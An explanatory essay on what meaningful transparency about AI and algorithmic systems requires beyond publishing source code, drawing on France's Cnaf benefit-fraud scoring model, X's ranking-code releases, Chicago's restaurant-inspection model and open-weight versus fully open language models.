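# Meaningful transparency in AI systems beyond releasing source code

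## What transparency is for and what an AI system consists of

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means that information about a system is available to people who can understand it and use it for some purpose. To provide it, organisations that build or use AI publish source code (the human-readable instructions of a program), release trained models for anyone to download, write documentation, answer questionnaires from public buyers, keep records of individual decisions, and list their systems in public registers. Publishing code is the most familiar of these measures, but code is only one of a system's several components, and most of the people the system affects cannot read it. Even so, people often speak as if publishing it were enough.

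*Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* (Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea, 2023) describes two ways researchers use the phrase "meaningful transparency". Some mean disclosing more about a system, such as its performance or the origin of its training data. Others mean that a particular group of people can understand the information and use it to check, contest or change something. The second sense is more demanding, since a publisher can satisfy the first without helping anybody.

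### The parts of a system

The French family benefits system is a good example because its national agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), has published a lot about one of its models. Cnaf heads a network of 101 local offices that pay benefits to 13.8 million households a month. The amounts depend largely on what claimants declare about their income, work and household. The rules are complicated, and claimants make mistakes that lead to both overpayments and underpayments. Since January 2026, the offices have used a rebuilt statistical model to rank claimants' files by the risk of a large overpayment, and inspectors use the ranking to help choose whom to check. The details come from Cnaf's technical note, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026).

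The **code** does two jobs. Training code fits the model to past cases, and running code applies the fitted model to every claimant's file once a month. What training produces is a set of numbers, the **weights**, which Cnaf follows statistical custom in calling coefficients. The model is a logistic regression, about the simplest thing that still passes for machine learning. Each fact about a household carries a coefficient; the program adds up the ones that apply, and a fixed formula squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

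score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Each x is a fact about the file (usually 1 if true, 0 if not), each b is the coefficient for that x, and b₀ is a starting value. A French deputy's written question, published by the Assemblée nationale, describes an older version in much the same way, with coefficients from −0.81 to +0.89.

Cnaf publishes its coefficients as odds ratios (e raised to the power b), which show how much a fact multiplies the odds of a large overpayment when everything else stays the same. The model has two variants, one for months before the agency began pre-filling income declarations and one for months after. In the later variant, a child over 19 in the household has an odds ratio of 2.1, so a file that would otherwise have a 20% chance of a large overpayment (odds of 0.25) has a chance of about 34% (odds of 0.525). One variant has 17 variables and the other has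 11, few enough for a reader to examine one at a time. Nobody can read the billions of weights in a large language model that way.

The **training data** are 12,000 files that Cnaf picked at random and checked, covering October 2021 to March 2023. If Cnaf had instead used files that inspectors already found suspicious, the weights would have reflected the inspectors' habits. Cnaf chose to have the model predict overpayments of at least €600 that had run for at least six months, which 18% of the sample had. Its reason for leaving out underpayments was that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. This choice of what to predict takes up very little of the code, but it determines what kind of error the inspectors look for.

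There are also **settings**, values that people choose by hand and can change without retraining the model. One is the minimum gap between two model-led checks on the same household, which Cnaf planned to increase from 12 or 18 months to 24 months, starting in March 2026. A system built on a language model would also have **prompts**, written instructions that accompany each request and steer the output, but Cnaf's model doesn't have any.

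The last part is the **organisation** and its rules. Inspectors receive a list of files in descending order of score, but they also consider other information and plan their rounds to save travel, so a high score does not always lead to a visit. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) stress the importance of this part. They treat automated decision-making as "arrangements of people and code", a phrase they borrow, and follow it from the decision to commission a system, through model building and daily use, to later investigation. They argue that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose chosen for it or in a bad assumption about its use.

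### Who wants to know, and why

Nobody needs all of this. What a person needs depends on what they are trying to do, and for the French model the needs might look like this:

| Audience | What they want to do | Information that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Find and fix faults | Code, training data, test results |
| Officials, including inspectors | Judge how far to rely on a score | What the score predicts, how often it misleads |
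| Auditors, regulators, courts | Test legality and performance | The version in force on a given date, records of checks and their results |
| Decision subjects, here the claimants | Understand and contest a check | Whether the score played a part, which facts about them went into it, where to object |
| The public, journalists, elected representatives | Debate whether the state should do this at all | Purpose, scale, effects on different groups, alternatives |

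*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) divides the purposes of transparency into individual and societal ones. Transparency can help individuals understand a decision and give them grounds for contesting it. At the societal level, it lets people hold organisations to account and encourages better behaviour. The paper also includes the possibility of action in its definition of transparency.

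Cobbe and colleagues doubt that the public is much interested in the inner workings of machine learning, and they object to the idea that it should be. People care about the purpose and outcome of the whole process, and they often have no real choice about submitting to it, so teaching them to read models puts the burden on the wrong party. Bates and colleagues likewise want less attention to the individual user and more to what diverse publics need for democratic debate.

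In *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, Heald (2022) distinguishes upwards transparency, in which those in authority observe the people below them, from downwards transparency, in which the governed observe their governors. Cnaf's model is a tool of upwards transparency that draws on two years of a household's affairs. The dispute over publishing the model is about downwards transparency, or how much the household gets to see in return.

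### Nominal and effective transparency

Heald's distinction between nominal and effective transparency best explains why publication so often disappoints. Transparency is *nominal* when an organisation complies, or appears to comply, with disclosure rules but obstacles to understanding keep the information from its audience. It is *effective* only when an audience can get the information, understand it and use it. In Heald's chart, the two rise together at first, then nominal transparency keeps rising while effective transparency levels off and falls. He calls the gap between them the "transparency illusion".

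His evidence comes from public accounts. In *Fiscal transparency* (2003) he had already found that British public finances were highly transparent by international standards, but that there was a major gap between rhetoric and practice. One sign of this gap was that the government kept changing its definitions of public spending. The later essay adds a reason to distrust scores that keep rising, which is that organisations subject to an index learn what earns a high score.

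The same document can provide effective transparency for one audience and nominal transparency for another. A statistician can use Cnaf's table of odds ratios to recompute the effect of any variable, but a claimant facing an inspection cannot learn from it whether the score played any part in selecting their file. It therefore matters that readers like the statistician exist. Kemper and Kolkman (2018) conclude in *Transparent to whom* that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience.

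More disclosure does not always help, either. Heald regards transparency as a means to other ends, which it can also damage. Officials who know that every draft will become public may stop writing candid ones, and too much material can overwhelm the people it was meant for. He thinks the best level of transparency may be short of full disclosure, and expects people to keep disagreeing about where it lies.

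### Transparency and accountability

Accountability requires more than information. In the scheme that Cobbe and colleagues take from the scholar Mark Bovens, an actor gives an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament, which can deliberate on the account and impose consequences. Transparency is meant only to make things visible. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) write in *Reclaiming transparency* that somebody must then take up the information, question it and demand a justification.

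The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen without transparency. Tax authorities relied on a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and some lost their children to foster care. People who tried to challenge the system were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs, which left the victims without evidence to contest the decisions.

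In France, some information has been released, but the consequences are still in dispute. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and a coalition of other organisations have taken Cnaf to the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, over what they regard as discriminatory scoring. Cnaf released the source code of its current model on 15 January 2026, after earlier refusing to disclose the code then in use. La Quadrature du Net welcomed the release in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), but added that "transparency alone is not enough".

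### Four criteria, applied

Cobbe and colleagues say that the information an organisation discloses supports meaningful accountability when it is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. Whether it meets each of these criteria depends on who is asking for it.

*Relevant* means suited to the particular relationship between those who owe an account and those they owe it to. The French litigants contest a decision from the time of the previous model, built in 2018, but the code that Cnaf published belongs to its successor. In its court filing, La Quadrature du Net (2026) reported that it had requested the 2018 model on 28 January and received no reply, so the litigants still did not have its variables or odds ratios. The January release is highly relevant to a debate about present policy but is largely the wrong document for the lawsuit.

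*Accurate* means correct, complete and representative. Cnaf's material is good by the standards of public agencies but falls short on all three. On correctness, the technical note states that Cnaf discarded at the outset all variables corresponding to the legal grounds of discrimination, except economic situation. Earlier in the note, however, Cnaf explains that it initially kept disability benefits, which dropped out later for statistical reasons. Minutes of an ethics working group published by Cnaf (2025) use the more careful wording "almost all". On completeness, the section on indirect discrimination gives a favourable conclusion but no figures for any group. Cnaf accepts that a full evaluation needs data on whom inspectors actually check, and has promised to monitor this. In *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales à l'ère de son industrialisation*, the French rights ombudsman,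 the Défenseur des droits (2026), calls the evaluation of automation's effects on targeted claimants deficient.

Representativeness is easier to miss. Cnaf stresses in its press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), that the model accounts for under 1% of all checks. That is true, but 92% of all checks are automatic corrections from data exchanges with other bodies. The technical note's figure for in-person checks, the most intrusive kind, is more informative because the model was behind 46% of them in 2024.

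*Proportionate* concerns how much detail the purpose calls for. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording and disclosing everything endangers privacy and can make important information harder to find. Agencies also worry that people will use the details to escape detection. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that such protests are often self-serving but sometimes sound, and that rules can often require enough disclosure to expose bias while leaving out what would help people game the system. Most of Cnaf's variables, such as a child's age, are hard to game, but one looks easier. The later variant raises the risk score by a factor of 2.9 for claimants who have at least twice lowered their pre-filled income, by more than €150 a month on average, without staff verifying the change. A dishonest reader now knows to keep the average below that threshold. An auditor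 needs the exact figure, but most other readers probably needed to know only that large unverified corrections raise the score.

*Comprehensible* means that the people owed an account can understand it. The annex to Cnaf's note does rather well on this, because it gives reasons for many of the numbers in ordinary language. For example, it explains that files managed by a guardian have an odds ratio of 0.3 because someone helps with the declarations. But the letters claimants receive after a check matter more to them than any annex, and the Défenseur des droits finds that these letters don't give sufficient reasons.

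### Seeing and knowing

Even information that met all four criteria might change nothing. Ananny and Crawford (2018) raise this worry in *Seeing without knowing*, the best-known critique of transparency as an ideal. They challenge the usually unstated assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works, and that knowing how it works means being able to govern it.

Both steps can fail. Engineers with complete access to image-recognition systems that mislabelled Black people could not say precisely where the errors arose. Code and data also give only a snapshot of a system that may keep changing. Governing through exposure depends on shame or sanction, and an organisation that fears neither can carry on in full view, leaving the public more cynical. Ananny and Crawford would rather have people look *across* a system, at the relations between its human and technical parts, than *inside*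 any one part.

The strength of these objections depends on the system. The technical ones are weak for Cnaf's model, because it is a short sum that the agency leaves unchanged for several years at a time. The point about looking across is stronger, because a list of coefficients doesn't show what inspectors do with the ranking.

Busuioc and colleagues reply that when a disclosure leads nowhere, the fault lies not with transparency but with the courts, parliaments and regulators that should have acted on it, and the remedy is to strengthen them. They add that not every citizen needs to understand the material, since journalists, academics and campaign groups can read it and raise the alarm on others' behalf. They also warn that once officials accept that revealing a system's inner workings is pointless, they can offer their own explanations instead, which outsiders cannot check. The disagreement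 is smaller than it sounds, because Ananny and Crawford grant that holding a system to account may require access to its code and deny only that access is enough.

The French dispute supports both points. La Quadrature du Net published a critical analysis of Cnaf's scoring in November 2023, based on source code, although the agency was then refusing to release the version in use. Without some code, there would have been much less to argue about. But the code could not have supplied the evidence that the coalition sent the court in December 2025, an internal Cnaf study from that year which, according to the group, recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects.

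## What releasing source code shows and what it leaves out

La Quadrature du Net could argue with Cnaf partly because it had some source code to read. How much code can show in general is a harder question. In the best-known sceptical answer, *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. The group, made up of computer scientists and lawyers, writes about programs that make official or commercial decisions, such as picking taxpayers for audit or granting visas. They disagree with most legal scholars, who believed that transparency would make such programs accountable.

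### Reading and testing

Someone who reads code without running it can see what data the program takes in, what kind of output it produces and where it treats one group of inputs differently from another. Mistakes are harder to spot. The Heartbleed bug, a flaw in widely used encryption software that endangered most internet users, came from a common programming error. It got through an open-source review and then remained publicly visible for two years. Even the best commercial tools for finding that class of error missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they searched for. Deliberate tricks can be even harder to spot. In an annual contest, programmers write code that looks innocent on inspection but covertly does something like miscounting votes.

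A program's behaviour also depends on things outside its code. Most programs rely on other software, and the same line of code can do something different when that software changes version. Some programs also behave differently depending on the time of day or the files on the machine.

The alternative to reading the source code is to run the program and examine its output, but there may be too many possible inputs to test them all. A form with 30 yes-or-no questions allows more than a billion combinations of answers, so a million tests would cover about a tenth of one per cent. The tester could not be certain about the rest, including forms that differ from a tested one in a single answer. Reading and testing work better together, because a reader who finds that the program handles a class of inputs identically needs to test only one of them.

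Even with the full source code, no general method can answer every question about what a program will do. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others don't. For example, no checker can always tell whether a program ever rejects applicants for being born in May. If one could, it could also tell whether any other program, P, finishes. Someone could write a new program that first runs P to the end and then rejects everyone born in May. The new program would reject them if and only if P finishes, so the checker's result would show whether P finishes.

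This theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular one. Cnaf's model is small enough that a laptop could try every combination of inputs. Large programs that weren't designed to be checked are harder to check, and Kroll and colleagues conclude that designers should build in the properties they want to guarantee from the start. Engineers already do this for some aircraft and spacecraft software to ensure that the software never crashes.

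### Whether the published code is the code in use

Even a reader who understood every line of the published code would not know whether the agency had run that code. Someone facing a tax audit may wonder whether the published rule selected them or an official did. To check by repeating the decision, they would need the inputs, which may include other people's private data, and a description of everything else on the computer that could have affected the result. Logs alone don't prove which code ran, because whoever controls the machine can rewrite them.

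Published code also goes out of date. Companies keep adjusting spam filters and search rankings to counter people who try to game them, and some machine-learning systems update themselves after every decision. By the time an outsider has analysed the disclosed version, that version may no longer be in use.

These problems are worse when a program relies on chance. The clearest example in Kroll and colleagues is a lottery in which a program gives each applicant a random number and the lowest numbers win. The code is simple, but running it again will produce different winners, so even an honest operator cannot prove that the announced winners came from the program. A dishonest operator can rerun it until a friend wins. If the friend has a one in a thousand chance, that will take about a thousand runs on average, which a computer can do quickly. The chosen run will look like any other, because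 the program could have produced any of the outcomes.

Better record-keeping alone can't show that a random draw was fair. Computers usually calculate "random" numbers from a starting value, called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If the operator publishes the seed, others can repeat the draw, but they can't tell whether the operator tried a thousand seeds and published the one that gave the desired result. A fair draw needs a seed that the operator could neither choose nor predict, and a result that the operator can't secretly discard.

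### Proving that a rule was followed without revealing it

Kroll and colleagues want operators to be able to prove that they followed an announced procedure, even when they have good reason to keep parts of it secret. They call this goal **procedural regularity**, and it has four parts:

- The operator applied the same rule in every case.
- The operator settled on the rule, and recorded it reliably, before knowing whom it would affect.
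- The rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controlled any of the random inputs.

This approach relies mainly on two tools from cryptography. The first is a **commitment**, which works like a document sealed in an envelope and left in public view. The agency takes the file that contains its rule, adds a long random string, and runs both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint, which the agency then publishes. Outsiders cannot work back from the fingerprint to the rule, and the random string prevents them from testing guesses. The agency cannot swap the rule later, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint. If a court wants to see the rule, the agency hands over the file and the string, and the court recalculates the fingerprint to check that it matches the published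 one.

In the French case, if Cnaf had published a commitment to its 2018 model at the time, the litigants could now check any file the agency gave them against that commitment. They would still need evidence that Cnaf had used that model.

The other tool, a **zero-knowledge proof**, deals with use. It lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The standard illustration has two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind man who doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, brings them out, and asks a woman who can see colours whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess. The odds against guessing correctly 20 times in a row are more than a million to one, so after 20 right answers he should believe that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know which one is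 red.

A computer can do something similar for a calculation. An agency that has committed to a scoring rule and to the data in a person's file can prove that applying that rule to that data gives the score it announced. The proof shows the person that the agency used the same rule for them as for everyone else, without revealing the rule or anyone's file.

The lottery also needs randomness from outside. Suppose the operator first commits to the program, the list of entrants and a secret number, say 4,182. Somebody then draws another number in public, say 7,305. The operator adds the two and uses the last four digits of the sum, 1,487, as the seed. (A real system would use much longer numbers.) The operator could not have chosen the seed, because it depended on the public draw, and whoever made the draw could not have chosen it without knowing the secret number. An operator who disliked the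 result could not start again without everyone noticing. Kroll and colleagues apply such tools to a lottery that the US State Department was then using to allocate a limited number of visas.

Proof that an agency applied its rule consistently may not be enough for a person affected by a decision. The rule itself can be bad, and Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a policy a good one. The proof also doesn't show that the data were right. If the file records the wrong income, the agency can still prove that it correctly computed a score from that income.

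### X and the missing numbers

A programmer wrote the lottery's rule, but in machine learning the rule emerges from training, so the code shows how the system learns without showing the rule itself. Cnaf disclosed its rule by publishing the coefficients along with the code. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has released code several times since Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and people have mostly argued about what each release left out.

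At the end of March 2023, Twitter published part of the code that selects and orders posts in its "For You" feed. Messing called the release highly redacted and incomplete in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, but saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. A former Twitter executive told Fortune (2023) that releasing the algorithm without the data was "completely dishonest", and that the company could not possibly release the data.

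X's 2023 release included some informative numbers, which showed how much each kind of reaction counted towards a post's score. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered was worth 75. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University pointed out that negative feedback, such as "not interested in this tweet", carried a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by spending some time on it. But the institute also noted that platforms adjust these numbers often, and that the company had already updated the file once since the release.

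On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the new version of the algorithm within a week, and to do so again every four weeks with notes for developers. The code appeared on 20 January. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, described it as the complete source code, but researchers who spoke to Engadget found much of the system missing. X had left out the trained model, any information about the training data and, "for security reasons", the numbers that set how much each reaction counts. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social media platforms to test other ways of ranking posts, could not reproduce the system.

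A small example shows why these omissions matter so much. X's model predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, and the program combines the predictions into a score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of a reaction, such as a like or a reply. Each w is a scoring weight, which sets how much that reaction counts. Scoring weights are settings, unlike the weights that a model learns in training. Suppose the model predicts that a user will like post A with probability 0.10 and reply to it with probability 0.01. For post B, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.03. The scoring weight for a like is always 1.

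| Scoring weight of a reply | Score of post A | Score of post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 | A |
| 10 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 | B |

The code is the same in both rows, but the rankings are opposite. The order flips when a reply counts for more than three likes, so a reader who knows the formula but not the scoring weights can't tell which post ranks first. Knowing the scoring weights wouldn't be enough either. If the reply weight stays at 10 but a retrained model puts the chance of a reply to post B at 0.01 instead of 0.03, B's score falls to 0.14 and A ranks first again.

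Some users drew confident conclusions from the January code anyway. One post with more than 350,000 views advised people that X would reward those who "conversate". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that people "can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released". He complained more broadly that such releases create a pretence of openness by giving the impression that outsiders could use them for an audit.

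Thickstun also thinks the system has become more opaque since 2023, because neural networks now make more of the decisions and even X's own engineers cannot see how those networks reach them. Lazzaroni made a similar point by contrasting the new model's predictions with an older, hard-coded score based on actual counts of likes and replies. That contrast looks overstated, because the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the 2023 formula as already using predicted probabilities. A comment in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to write a right-wing slant into the code. A model that has learned that anger attracts reactions will favour angry posts, and populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of those reactions. Researchers could not confirm or refute this from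 the code alone. They would need the trained model or a large sample of what users actually saw.

The four-weekly updates did not arrive on schedule. The next large one came on 15 May, more than 16 weeks after the first release, and another followed on 13 August, by which time seven updates were due under Musk's timetable.

The May update added some substance. Bessi, who writes about machine-learning systems, described it as a change from "open source dump" to "runnable system", since X now supplied a small pre-trained model and a script that selected and ranked posts on an ordinary computer. Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, reached nearly the opposite verdict, because the instructions for building the program were missing and the code referred to more than 60 named settings, including the scoring weights for likes and reports, in a module that X had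 not published. Both accounts can be right, because the script for running the small model is separate from the code that Roberg tried to build. Readers can also learn from the change notes published by xAI, Musk's AI company, which hosts the code. The notes list the information that the system gathers about a user before ranking anything, including followed topics, IP address and posts it has already shown.

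In July, Musk went further and promised to publish X's entire codebase once the company had finished a security review. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. This time, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026), X would also invite outside reviewers to confirm that the published code matched what was running on its servers, which publishing the code cannot prove by itself. X does not appear to have published the results of any such review.

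The codebase X released in August was 10 to 15 times its previous size and now included the scoring weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reproduces a TechCrunch report. An outsider could therefore fill in the w's in the formula but could not compute the p's, because X had still not released the trained weights of the live model that produces them. X also introduced a tool that lets users who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file showing whether X has labeled their account or posts in ways that might limit how many people see them.

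X said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether the platform was limiting their reach and whether the system was fair (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). The tool may well help users judge whether their reach is being limited, and for many of them it is probably more useful than the code. It is less suited to judging fairness because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, people who each examine their own case cannot detect discrimination without a comparison across many people.

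### Chicago's restaurant inspections

Open code has been more useful in Chicago, where the health department inspects over 15,000 restaurants and other food businesses. In 2015 it began using a model to decide which to visit first, based on how likely each was to have a critical violation, meaning an immediate health hazard. The city published both the source code and the training data. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) describe their paper, *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, as the first independent analysis of the model.

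The model is a logistic regression, like Cnaf's, with 16 variables. Ten describe the business and its surroundings, such as past violations, an alcohol licence or burglaries nearby. The other six record which group of inspectors made the last visit. The city had sorted inspectors into six colour-named groups, by how strongly each inspector affected the prediction, to protect their identities.

These groups mattered more than anything else in the model. In the training data, "purple" inspectors found critical violations on 40.6% of their visits and "brown" inspectors on 2.4%. The coefficients are 1.555 for purple and −1.306 for brown, so the model gives a restaurant last seen by a purple inspector about 17 times the odds of an otherwise identical restaurant last seen by a brown one. A critical violation at the previous inspection multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. The analysts found that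 in the city's two-month test, the model had put all 99 businesses last visited by purple inspectors among the first 234 of 1,637 inspections.

The gap may exist because purple inspectors are stricter or because they covered riskier restaurants. Studies from other places, including one of 190 inspectors in Tennessee, support the idea that inspectors vary. Of the 99 businesses, 43 were cited for violations, a high rate, so the variable helps predict citations. But Kannan and colleagues consider it unfair because a restaurant has no control over who inspects it. The harm is limited because the model was meant to change the order of routine inspections, not their number.

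They also questioned how much the model helped. In the city's simulation, the model brought inspectors to restaurants with critical violations 7.4 days earlier on average. That figure depends on the assumption that a restaurant cited on one day would have been cited on any other day in the test period. But in 8,783 inspections of common restaurant chains, two violations related to food temperature and storage were more frequent in warmer months, so the date of a visit can affect what inspectors find.

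After 2015, inspectors found more violations than before, both on visits prompted by complaints and on routine visits. If they had been catching problems earlier, they would probably have found no more violations on complaint visits than before, and perhaps fewer. The mix of restaurants may have changed, or better training may have made inspectors stricter. Kannan and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether the model had led to earlier discoveries.

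The code alone would have shown that the model used inspector groups, but the analysts needed the coefficients and the training data to measure the groups' influence. For the period after 2015, they also needed records of 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 complaint inspections, which the city publishes on its data portal whether or not anyone is studying the model. The work took time and skill, and although anyone could have done it from 2015, nobody did for four years. The analysis covered only the model, not the department's actual schedules, which the director of food protection draws up using the scores and other knowledge.

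### When "not enough" becomes an excuse

Officials might conclude that because source code proves so little, they don't need to release it. Busuioc and colleagues worry about this reasoning and expect officials to offer explanations instead of documents. Explanations are easier to read than raw material, but they leave more room to "cook" the information. Once people dismiss disclosure as "inadequate", organisations can keep their secrets, add to them, and present the result as legitimate.

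Busuioc and colleagues were criticizing the European Union's draft AI Act, which they thought relied on explanations while protecting secrecy. Their criticism applies only partly to Kroll and colleagues, because outsiders can check a zero-knowledge proof, unlike an operator's own account of a secret system. Kroll and colleagues also accept that full or partial transparency can be helpful in many cases. But they think disclosure is often dispensable, while Busuioc and colleagues regard it as necessary, though not enough.

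X's record gives some reason to be suspicious of secrecy. In January 2026 the company withheld its scoring weights for security reasons, and in August it published them. X may have fixed the problem in the meantime, but the need for secrecy was evidently not permanent.

The Chicago case is the stronger argument for disclosure. The model applied one formula to every restaurant. The city could have sealed that formula in advance and proved in each case that it had used nothing else, which would have fully met the standard of procedural regularity. But the restaurants at the front of the queue would have had no way of knowing that the formula gave weight to the last inspector.

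## What weights, training data and documentation add

The analysts in Chicago could measure how much the inspector groups mattered because the city had published its training data as well as its code. Organisations that release large AI models usually publish less. A typical "open" release has the weights, a technical report and a licence, but not the training data. Each component lets outsiders do something different, and some are of little use without the others.

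### The components of a release

Anyone with the **weights** and a powerful enough computer can run the model, test it on any input and change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples. CNIL's *Open source practices in artificial intelligence*, a study by the French data protection authority, explains that outsiders can run a model to check, for example, whether it has memorised personal data, generates hateful content or performs as well as its developer says.

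Downloaded weights also stay the same from one test to the next. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a paper that calls for publicly funded AI, points out that researchers who test a model through a company's online service often can't verify which version they are testing. The company can also monitor their use or withdraw their access. Nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, which also makes releasing them risky.

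Weights alone don't reveal why a model behaves as it does. Suppose a tester finds that a model gives worse medical advice about women than about men. The tester can measure the fault and may be able to reduce it by fine-tuning, but can't tell from the weights whether it came from the original texts, the developer's filtering of them or a later stage of training.

A search for the cause would begin with the **training data**. Outsiders who have them can check whether the data represent the people the model will be used on, and whether the developer was allowed to use them. For example, CNIL mentions a website, "Have I Been Trained?", that lets people check whether an image is in the LAION collections, which developers have used to train image models. Training data also help outsiders judge test scores. If 30 of the 100 questions in a test were in the training data, the model may have memorised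 those answers, which would inflate its score.

The **training code** shows how the developer filtered the data and trained the model. With both the code and the data, others can try to reproduce the model, but this is expensive. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B, a fairly small language model, cost $10 million to build, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. These figures appear in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual assessment of what AI companies disclose. Researchers with less money can still read the code to see what the developer filtered out, or train a much smaller model with one source of data removed and compare the results.

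**Evaluation code** lets outsiders repeat the developer's tests. Details as small as the exact wording of a prompt can change a score considerably. Without the code, a researcher who gets a lower score than the developer won't know whether the developer exaggerated or the two tests differed.

**Documentation** is the only component that most people can read. It usually includes a model card, which briefly describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Good documentation can also explain things that the data don't show. For instance, a dataset may record that somebody labelled a comment as abusive, but not what instructions that person received. CNIL therefore ranks a release that includes data higher if the developer also documents how it collected, labelled and processed them. But documentation is the developer's own account, so readers need the other components to check it.

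The **licence** determines what people may do with everything else that is released, though it reveals nothing about the model itself. Tan and colleagues note that open-source developers have widely criticised the licence for Meta's Llama models, which contains restrictions and which Meta can revoke. Someone who corrected such a model could lose the right to use their own version. Some developers have better reasons for imposing restrictions. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) cites the Open Responsible AI Licences, which let people share and modify a model but forbid certain harmful uses.

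### An open-weight model and a fully open one

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a well-known open-weight model. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released in November 2025, is fully open.

| Component | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Final version | Final version and versions saved during training |
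| Training data | Size only | Published |
| Training code | Not published, though a paper describes the methods | Published |
| Evaluation code | Not enough to repeat the tests | Published |
| Documentation | Technical report | Technical report and documentation of the data |
| Licence | Permissive (MIT) | Permissive (Apache 2.0) |

The licences allow anyone to run and change either model, but Olmo is easier to run because its smaller version has 7 billion weights and fits on a good laptop. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each, so it needs a server with several specialised chips.

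The more important difference is that training data helps researchers investigate why a model makes an error. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo give the same false account of a historical event. With either model, a researcher can rephrase the question, measure how often the error occurs and fine-tune the model to correct it. With Olmo, the researcher can also search the training data for the false account. Ai2's OlmoTrace tool finds passages in the data that match the model's output word for word. A match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, but the researcher could remove such passages, retrain a small model and see whether the error disappears.

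However, most people use models they can't examine in this way. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) states that fully open projects typically get less attention and use than large companies' models.

### Whether open source requires open data

DeepSeek-R1 is often called open source, but whether it qualifies depends on the definition. The most influential one comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Under its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, people must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must therefore release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially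 equivalent system".

The developer doesn't have to release all the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes:

- Open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. The developer must share them.
- Public data, which anyone can inspect but not necessarily republish. The developer must say where to find them.
- Obtainable data, which others can get, perhaps for a fee. The developer must again say where.
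- Unshareable data, such as medical records. The developer must describe them in detail, so that a hospital, for instance, could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

DeepSeek-R1 fails this definition because DeepSeek published neither its training code nor a full account of its data. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, an earlier version of Olmo, Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both.

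Critics think the OSI should have required the release of all training data. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports their view that releasing anything less makes models harder to reproduce and harms transparency and security. Some also argue that training data are to AI what source code is to ordinary software, since the weights are a statistical summary of the data.

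The OSI rejects the comparison between training data and source code because programmers need source code to modify a program, but AI developers don't necessarily need the original data to modify a trained model. Requiring developers to publish their training data could also force them to break the law, according to an article published by All Things Open, because the European Union allows them to train on some copyrighted material that they may not redistribute. The OSI adds that such a requirement would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude most medical models.

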